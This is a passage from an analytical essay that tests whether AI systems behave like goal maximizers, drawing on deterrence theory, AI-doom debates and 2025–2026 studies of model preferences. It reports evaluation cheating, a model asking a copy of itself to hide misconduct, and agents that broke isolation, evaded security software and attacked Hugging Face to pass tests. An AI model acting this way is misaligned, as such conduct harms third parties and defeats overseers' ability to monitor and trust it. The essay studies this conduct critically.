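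Fearon thinks this is roughly what Lebow and Stein did. By discarding the cases with less credible threats, they kept the ones in which the challenger had expected resistance and gone ahead anyway. He illustrates the argument with July 1914. Austria was almost certain that Serbia would fight, so Serbia's mobilization was entirely believable but changed nothing. The German chancellor apparently thought there was about an even chance that Russia would intervene, and a lower chance that Britain would. The Germans doubted British warnings the longest, yet a British warning made the chancellor urge restraint on Vienna, though too late. This fits the theory well, but one much-debated crisis can't confirm it.

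Statistical work provides better evidence. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, used Huth and Russett's data to test a model of how states signal in a crisis. *Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence* presents new data for 1895 to 1985, with compromise as a third possible outcome, and supports theorists' expectations about the effects of selection. Signorino and Tarar (2006) found that many of the factors involved can raise the chance of success over part of their range and lower it over another, so a researcher who looks only for a steady rise could miss a real effect. According to *Practicing Coercion*, Lebow and Stein's own data support the theory's core hypotheses more strongly than the data its proponents compiled.

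If Fearon is right, neither evidence that leaders didn't calculate nor a low success rate in crises could refute the classical theory. But the critics were right that the theory was incomplete. It described a single decision to attack and left out the exchange of signals before it, so its users expected credible threats to work best in the cases where they work worst. Correcting this error took a better formal model, which still assumed rational governments.

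### Adjusting a theory after the fact

A skeptic could say that Fearon saved the theory by changing it after the data seemed to contradict it. In their 1994 book *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory*, Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made this complaint about rational choice theory in general. They argued that its practitioners often started with a known fact and then looked for assumptions under which a rational agent would have produced it.

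Voting was one of their main examples. Let p be the probability that one vote decides an election, B the benefit to the voter if her side wins, and C the cost of going to the polls. The reward for voting is then

R = p × B − C

If a vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election (p), and the preferred outcome is worth $10,000 to the voter (B), the expected benefit of voting is a tenth of a cent. That is less than the time and trouble of voting (C) for almost everyone, so almost nobody should vote. In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term, D, for the satisfaction of doing one's duty, which made the reward for voting R = p × B − C + D. The equation now fits any turnout, because a theorist who sees people voting can always infer that D was large enough. The utility function over whole histories has the same defect, because it makes every agent a maximizer.

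Correct deductions from an assumption chosen to fit the facts don't test the assumption. This is true even if formal methods are indispensable, as some theorists thought. Walt (1999) quotes one who held that the study of politics requires "sophisticated tools of deduction". The political scientist Bernard Grofman argued, more usefully, that the theory should explain changes in turnout, not its level. Whatever D is, if it stays about the same from one election to the next, fewer people should vote when voting becomes more troublesome, and this prediction can fail. But the theory explains less about close elections than its defenders might like. If p rises tenfold, to one in a million, the expected benefit in the example is still only a cent.

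Scientists in other fields also change theories after the fact, and sometimes they are right to. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury and found nothing. Both times they could work out from the adjusted theory where to look for the planet. Researchers could also check Fearon's change, which implies that once a crisis has begun, deterrence should fail more often if an alliance or anything else made the defender look committed beforehand. By this standard, supporters of the optimizer model may revise it as often as they like if each revision rules out something the old version allowed.

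### Whether predictions of AI doom can fail

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu apply the same complaint to AI risk. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They ask for a theory with some evidence behind it, not proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists. They consider a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligence but none about earlier systems.

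Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence about earlier systems. Their online appendix lists six kinds of bad behavior by chatbots, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. Barnett and colleagues are right that the list doesn't show the drives to be alien, but it gives little support to their own theory either. A machine with a very strange goal might use blackmail because it works, and so might a machine that had absorbed human vices from its training text.

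In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point rebuttal on LessWrong, S.K. looks for behavior that the two theories predict differently. S.K.'s example is a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and asked users to post messages about it, which few humans would do. S.K. also questions whether human drives would be reassuring, given what ordinary Germans came to support under the Nazis. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued that a single superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be a disaster. If they are right, the dispute over alien drives matters to Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument but not to Bostrom's, which needs only a goal that differs from ours.

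Friendly behavior is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models noisy evidence because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could dismiss anyone's good behavior this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

Probability theory makes the disagreement clearer. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how much better one predicts it:

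new odds = old odds × P(evidence | friendly) / P(evidence | unfriendly)

Suppose a friendly model would give kind answers 99 per cent of the time, and an unfriendly one trained to sound friendly would give them 95 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so a kind answer moves someone from even odds to only 51 per cent confidence that the model is friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such evidence is weak. The coworker's cookies are weak evidence too. We trust the coworker because we have known many people, very few of whom were poisoners, and we have no comparable experience of superintelligent machines. But the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the odds we start with, and weak evidence of friendliness doesn't justify starting with a high probability of doom.

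Barnett and colleagues also weaken their case by making two inconsistent complaints. They say the theory makes no predictions about current systems, but also that it would "most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. If the theory does predict this, the evidence they cite counts against it, and it isn't unfalsifiable. S.K. denies that the theory predicts such plots now, because no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. This reply is reasonable, but a defender must then say how capable a system would have to be before the absence of any attempt became surprising.

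Some defenders answer that optimists are in the same position. If both sides expect the same events until machines become able to take over, neither has made a riskier prediction so far. They are right about the evidence, but if results can't yet distinguish two forecasts, both forecasters should be unsure, and the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses very little doubt.

Past predictions might help to test an idealized model of an agent. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make them behave well, and then claimed that their theory had always allowed for both. Researchers knew that AI systems could exploit flaws in their rewards before Yudkowsky wrote about friendly AI, so predicting more of this is weak evidence for a theory, though admirers sometimes credit his institute with the prediction. A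 commenter on the forum found an example in a 1998 paper about a simulated cyclist, whose designers rewarded it for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can learn enough in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can test their ideas only on machines too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work on the first try with a machine that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs are like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world, and they expect people to find and fix problems during that period. Both accounts assume that weak systems can be tested, but they disagree about whether the results would carry over to strong ones. A gradual rise in capability doesn't guarantee that they would, because Bostrom's treacherous turn could be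 abrupt even if the machine's abilities had grown slowly.

### What an informative model would need

If testing a real agent might kill us, perhaps we could use mathematics instead. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a formal model would have to contain to be useful. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal an agent might have, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. They don't say whether they believe the hypothesis.

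Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with an example. Alice aims a rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model doesn't have to be accurate in every respect to settle the argument, but it has to include the Moon's motion and the rocket's travel time. Precision about other things can't make up for leaving these out. Kovarik and colleagues apply the same test to each step of a standard argument for extinction risk from AI.

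| Step in the argument | What a model must include | A setting that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People can't fully specify their values | "Human" and "harm" are not basic elements but depend on simpler ones | An agent with two actions labeled "help" and "harm" |
| A flawed goal gives the agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings | The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference space full of inert objects |
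| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game |
| A powerful agent can get around restrictions | At least one way around them, such as persuading others, making copies of itself, tampering with the restrictions or doing something its designers didn't foresee | A model of Earth built inside the game *Minecraft* |

They add two general requirements. First, the modeler must have tried to represent the real phenomenon. Chess isn't a model of war between medieval kingdoms just because it has knights. Second, a team of outstanding experts should be able to find strategies for the agent and prove that they are nearly optimal.

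The last requirement conflicts with the others, and the real world meets all but that one. Simple decision problems and some versions of poker are solvable but leave out nearly everything in the table. Each item in the table makes a model harder to analyze, and none of Kovarik and colleagues' illustrative examples can be solved. Experiments could replace proofs, but they might require building ever more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, if it exists, might be "invisible to current scientific methods".

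The earlier chess robot example shows how hard the conditions are to meet. In that example, the robot's wins and its plug are basic elements, the robot can't dismantle anything for parts, and no outcome represents extinction. The arithmetic explains why a maximizer would protect itself, but it doesn't establish that humanity would die as a result.

Kovarik and colleagues suggest but don't prove that every adequate model must be too complex to solve. They also suggest dividing the problem into parts that simpler models could handle, as Tarsney did for power-seeking and Taylor for limited optimization. A more serious limitation is that their hypothesis concerns unlimited optimization, so even a complete proof wouldn't show how much optimization it takes to cause a catastrophe, or whether anyone could build a machine capable of that much. Barnett and colleagues consider the lack of tests a fault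 in the theory, but Kovarik and colleagues suggest that it might be due to the subject itself. If so, the lack of proof should neither reassure anyone nor make anyone confident of disaster.

### What each reading predicts

The case for a maximizer is easier to test if its defenders say which kind of claim they are making. The table gives the evidence for and against three readings of the optimizer model. More than one reading could be right, since the maximizer could be both a good limiting case and a good forecast.

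| Reading | What we should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The maximizer is a limiting case | More capable systems make more consistent choices and pursue goals more persistently | Capability rises while consistency and persistence stay the same or fall |
| The omissions are a blind spot | Adding the missing feature removes the dangerous conclusion from the model, and the dangerous behavior from real systems | The danger remains after the feature is added |
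| The maximizer is a forecast | Named behaviors, such as resisting shutdown without instructions to do so, appear by a stage announced in advance | Systems pass that stage without them |

To test the limiting case, researchers have to fix the options beforehand, or any pattern of choices will count as consistent. They could ask a system to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A. A system that chose at random would produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. If the rate falls toward zero as systems become more capable, that supports the claim that they approach the maximizer. But forcing a system to choose every time conceals options that it can't rank. To detect those, researchers could add a small bonus to one option, like the $100 in the emigration example. If the system still sometimes picks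 each option, its preferences are probably incomplete, and it isn't approaching the maximizer in the respect that matters for shutdown.

Greater consistency could also have a harmless cause. Developers reward systems for giving the same answer to the same question, and a system could become very consistent at staying within a narrow role. So a positive result would support the limiting case but would not show that the limit is dangerous.

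Testing the blind-spot reading requires work on both the model and real machines. In theory, incomplete preferences already remove the chess robot's reason to stop people from unplugging it. To test this in practice, researchers could train two otherwise similar systems, one with the feature the model leaves out and one without it, and give both the same opportunity to avoid shutdown. If the systems behaved alike, either the feature didn't matter or training had failed to produce it, and researchers would need a separate check to tell which. The deterrence dispute shows why they should also be careful about which cases they study. If developers release only systems that passed their safety tests, researchers will learn little from released systems about what training usually produces.

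A forecast needs to specify a level of capability that both sides can recognize, such as being able to complete tasks of a given length without help. "Sufficiently intelligent" doesn't qualify, because a defender can always say that a well-behaved system wasn't intelligent enough. The forecaster should also say how often she expects the behavior and whether it has to appear in ordinary use or whether a test designed to provoke it is enough.

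Several commonly cited observations are compatible with all three readings. One is good behavior by a system too weak to gain anything from misbehaving. Another is an inconsistent choice by a present-day system, since the limiting case allows for inconsistency far from the limit, and a forecast may concern later machines. A third is a single alarming incident in an artificial test, unless somebody predicted how often such incidents would occur. A fourth is a system exploiting a badly written reward, as the simulated cyclist of 1998 did. On the limiting-case reading, that is what stronger optimization looks like. A critic who suspects a blind spot will blame the reward and point out that the system had no wider aims, and a forecaster will call it an early stage.

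## What AI systems have shown so far

If the maximizer is a limiting case, more capable AI systems should make more consistent choices and pursue goals more persistently. Since early 2025, researchers have looked for both trends in language models, with mixed results. Some evidence about persistence also came by accident in the summer of 2026, when several hundred AI agents broke into another company's computers to try to pass a test.

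### Choices that fit a utility function

The best evidence for growing consistency comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team led by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. The researchers showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer with a single letter. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

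They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility, μ_x, and a spread, σ_x, which allows for some wavering. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

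A single utility function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as a maximizer would. In 20 invented scenarios, they tended to value a situation according to how likely it was to end well. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

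These results favor the limiting-case reading on transitivity, but they are weaker evidence about completeness, which matters more for shutdown. Mazeika and colleagues took greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but forced choices hide preferential gaps. Averaging over the two orders of the options can also mislead, because a model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time and look indifferent between them.

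The preferences were only partly alarming. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by physical force, but also to future changes in their own values, which fits Bostrom's claim that agents will try to keep their goals. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers are unlikely to have intended. But these findings all come from the models' answers to questions, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

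### Changing the question

Philosophers often object that anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether it extends to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran this test with statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They built a "ladder" of seven versions of each statement, each step adding more of whatever made the outcome desirable. A ladder might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. After checks, they kept 100 ladders and compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each.

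A model with consistent values should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one. Ajayi and colleagues counted a series of seven results as consistent only if the model's rate of choosing the ladder statement never fell from one step to the next. The table shows the share of consistent series for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
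|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, which counts against the claim that consistency grows with scale. All three models did better when given time to reason. A defender of the limiting-case reading could fairly say that reasoning is a form of capability, so the evidence is mixed.

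The test is also strict, because a single changed answer out of 20 can make a series fail. If seven different rates came in random order, only one series in 5,040 would rise at every step, so even the smallest model was far from choosing at random (although a series that stays flat also passes). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 helped decide which to keep, so the standard of correctness came partly from other language models. Some apparent inconsistencies may be disagreements with those models about what is desirable.

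Simpler changes can also alter a model's answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models' judgments shifted with the order of the options, the wording of the question and the option used as a baseline. In one study, models judging other models' answers had cyclical preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so the final ranking depended on the baseline.

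Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem when they asked models to estimate what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate them for swapping the first for the second. The models' answers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarize. Because these were estimates of someone else's preferences, they are only indirect evidence about a model's own. The inconsistency matters for an agent that acts on such estimates, because it would be maximizing something its user doesn't consistently want.

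These studies are compatible with *Utility Engineering*, which deliberately averaged over some of the variation that its critics measure. A model can have a stable average preference and still change its answer when somebody rephrases the question. But Bostrom's argument depends on a machine keeping its goal as circumstances change, and a stable average doesn't show that a model would do this.

### Preferring an outcome and working for it

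The optimizer model also assumes that an agent will act to bring about whatever it ranks highly. People often don't, and language models may not either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first replicated the earlier finding. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

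They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt.

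| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked high | Prize the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to, so their usual writing was below their best. But offering them a prize that matched their stated preferences made no detectable difference. The judges noticed the effect of the other changes, so they could detect differences in quality.

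The result is limited because in three of the four subject areas, the prizes were lives saved in different groups, so even the low-ranked prize was a good cause. In the bottom row, models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which suggests that they do respond to consequences when the difference is larger. Zhou and Ackerman also report that Slama and colleagues found models' preferences reflected in their donation advice and refusals, but not reliably in the quality of their work.

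This study provides little evidence for or against the limiting case, because it doesn't measure whether the gap between preference and effort narrows as models improve. It does undermine a common inference from the earlier work, that a system with a consistent ranking of outcomes is a maximizer. A maximizer also has to choose its actions by that ranking.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A capable system might do harm by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, as the optimizer model predicts, or by behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the balance between these by running the same model on the same task many times. They used a standard statistical formula:

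error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but all of it comes from variance because the answers average 10. A third model that alternates between 10 and 14 has an average answer of 12, so its squared bias and variance are both 4.

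Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third. Their main experiments used a version of the formula for multiple-choice questions, where a model whose errors are consistent picks the same wrong option every time.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. A skeptic could reply that a model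 may reason longer because it is already unsure.

The effect of size was less clear. On easy questions, inconsistent error made up a smaller share of total error in larger Qwen3 models, as the limiting-case reading predicts. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

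On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hägele and colleagues concluded that incoherence increasingly dominates "systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder. Several readers thought this went too far. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one and that the experiments don't justify conclusions about future alignment. The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open. The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* says that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

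A numerical example shows why the word is misleading. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The larger model is better on both measures, and its total error is 3 instead of 12. Yet its error-incoherence, which is variance's share of the total, is 67 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the small model. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, told a critic not to confuse the total error with this share. They are separate quantities, as he says, and AI companies could reduce the total without changing the share. But someone who worries about a machine pursuing the wrong goal needs to know the amount of consistent error, which the share doesn't measure.

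The tests also had well-defined right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched those answers reasonably well. They warn that where developers specify an objective badly, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models get better at everything else. Bostrom's argument is about that situation. The study is decent evidence that scale alone doesn't produce reliable optimizers, but it provides little evidence about what a reliable optimizer with a badly specified goal would do.

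### Using ability to reach a goal

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Suppose it can look up the price of a flight and compare two prices, but when someone asks for the cheapest of 20 flights, it checks five and stops. A pure maximizer would check all 20 if checking took no time or effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two explanations, because success at a task is better evidence of capability than of goal-directedness. Its four tasks require a model to combine several abilities toward a larger goal. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed.

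In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal activity as well as its behavior. They had an agent navigate to a target on a grid with obstacles and compared its moves with the best possible ones. The agent did worse on harder grids, but its performance changed little when the grid was altered without changing its difficulty. The model's internal activity contained a rough map of the agent's position and the target's, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is better evidence of a goal than behavior alone, because a system could reach a target by habit without representing where the target is.

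Both results are mostly neutral, since all three readings of the optimizer model allow present-day systems to be less than fully goal-directed. The studies also concern goals that researchers gave the AI systems, whereas the argument for catastrophe depends on goals that nobody meant a system to have.

### The case against the paperclip maximizer

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think there is a simple reason language models don't fit the classic picture. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that Bostrom, Omohundro and others developed their arguments before language models existed. They argue that a system that learns mainly by imitating human writing will tend to pick up roughly human goals along with human reasoning. The classic arguments implied that large gains in reasoning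 would bring a tendency to maximize. Salib and Goldstein write that language models have made such gains but "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind."

Salib also questions Omohundro's assumption that a capable machine would improve itself. People can't be sure that a more powerful AI will share their goals, and an AI would face the same problem with a more powerful version of itself, so it might decide that self-improvement was too risky.

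This argument supports the blind-spot reading, with imitation as the feature that the optimizer model leaves out. But Salib and Goldstein don't conclude that AI is safe. They note that developers had begun to add a second stage of training, which rewards models when their long chains of reasoning reach correct answers that a computer can check. A similar method produced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to play chess in ways that people found alien. They warn that if imitation made models humanlike, this training could undo some of that effect.

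Salib and Goldstein also worry about a risk that doesn't depend on maximizing. Competition for scarce resources drives humans to crime and war, and AI systems with ordinary, humanlike goals might come into conflict with people for the same reasons. Salib and Goldstein propose giving sufficiently capable systems some legal rights, such as the right to hold property and make contracts, so that both sides would have more to gain from cooperating.

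### Agents that pursued the score

Salib and Goldstein's warning about training looked more pressing a year later. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

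| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also notes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

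Like the simulated cyclist's circling, the cheating on its own doesn't favor any of the three readings. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was fairly open, because OpenAI would probably have noticed something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

METR has some specific grounds for suspicion, since OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. Evidence could also count against the suspicion, though it may sound unfalsifiable. METR says deep access to OpenAI's internal systems would help settle the matter.

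In July, AI agents went further during a test of hacking skill run by OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, and an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets were impossible to break into by the permitted route. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

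Wijk and colleagues examined the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in learning about or reaching the program that would score their work, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared resources or credentials. This is much closer to instrumental convergence than the cheating in June was. The agents had different tasks, but they sought similar information, access and help because these would be useful for passing.

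Some of the agents' reasoning even resembled an expected utility calculation. One agent called off a risky experiment shortly before handing in its work. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and that the risk to its own task was perhaps more than 20 per cent.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but most carried on. One of these gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to deceive a real person by email. As in Payne's crisis simulations, the models could describe a norm correctly and then break it. This makes it less likely that adding knowledge of human norms to the optimizer model would remove the danger.

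Several features of the incident make it hard to generalize from. Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators describe as highly persistent and that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents that found the message board usually had impossible tasks, so they aren't typical of agents in general, just as crises aren't typical of relations between states. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, and they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort through the records, including the agents' reasons for joining, and didn't have time to check that part of the analysis carefully.

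The incident can't confirm the forecast reading either, at least as anyone had stated it. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that advanced systems would seek resources, and the agents did, but he didn't say how capable systems would have to be or how often it would happen.

### Whether wanting a score is a stable goal

These agents may have pursued a high score relentlessly in one task without caring about scores in general. Training may have taught them to look for any other way to pass when a task with a scorer looks impossible. That would be a habit that starts and ends with the task rather than a fixed goal.

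The evidence for something more general is that similar conduct appeared in different settings. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks in June and took part in the attack during a hacking test in July. OpenAI has also said that its agents were using unauthorized message boards in training from May. But in all of these settings, success on a task would earn the agent a score or a reward, so a habit of beating scorers would explain the conduct just as well as a lasting desire for high scores would.

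The way the agents hid their actions also suggests a narrow aim. They worked hard to make their records look legitimate to the automated scorer and often tried to evade security software that blocked them, but they very rarely reasoned about deceiving people. An agent with long-term plans of its own would have had good reason to worry about the humans who could shut it down or retrain it. Wijk and colleagues caution that their search could have missed subtler attempts.

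The agents' willingness to help one another is more puzzling. Some took risks with their own tasks, or gave up on them, to get information that only other agents could use. An agent that cared only about its own score had no reason to do this. If it cared about the total number of passes, it could have a good reason. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment would eliminate that chance but raise the chances of 100 other agents by 1 percentage point each. By running the experiment, it gives up 0.02 of an expected pass and adds one expected pass across the other agents.

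One agent that was running low on computing budget handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger remaining budget. Bostrom had allowed for this kind of behavior when he said that an agent might accept its own shutdown if a successor would pursue the same goal.

But most of the agents that made sacrifices had little to lose. Agents usually recruited volunteers with little budget left, and many volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero," before agreeing to end its run early. It still had a large budget, though, and agreed only after others pressured it. Deference to the group may explain its agreement as well as a shared goal does.

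The agents' biggest mistake is weak evidence about whether they behaved like maximizers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed. They kept going because they thought a second check would examine how they had got those answers, but OpenAI wasn't using one. A maximizer acts on what it believes, so one with the same false belief might have done the same.

A goal that lasts only as long as the task can still cause serious harm, especially when the task runs for days and hundreds of agents work on it together. But such a goal gives an agent no reason to wait until a later task to make a treacherous turn.

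Researchers could test for a longer-lasting goal by offering an agent a choice between a better score now and an advantage that would help only in later, unrelated tasks. If the agent kept choosing the advantage when the tasks and wording changed, that would be evidence of a goal that extends beyond the task. The July investigation couldn't provide such evidence because its agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behavior, whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.
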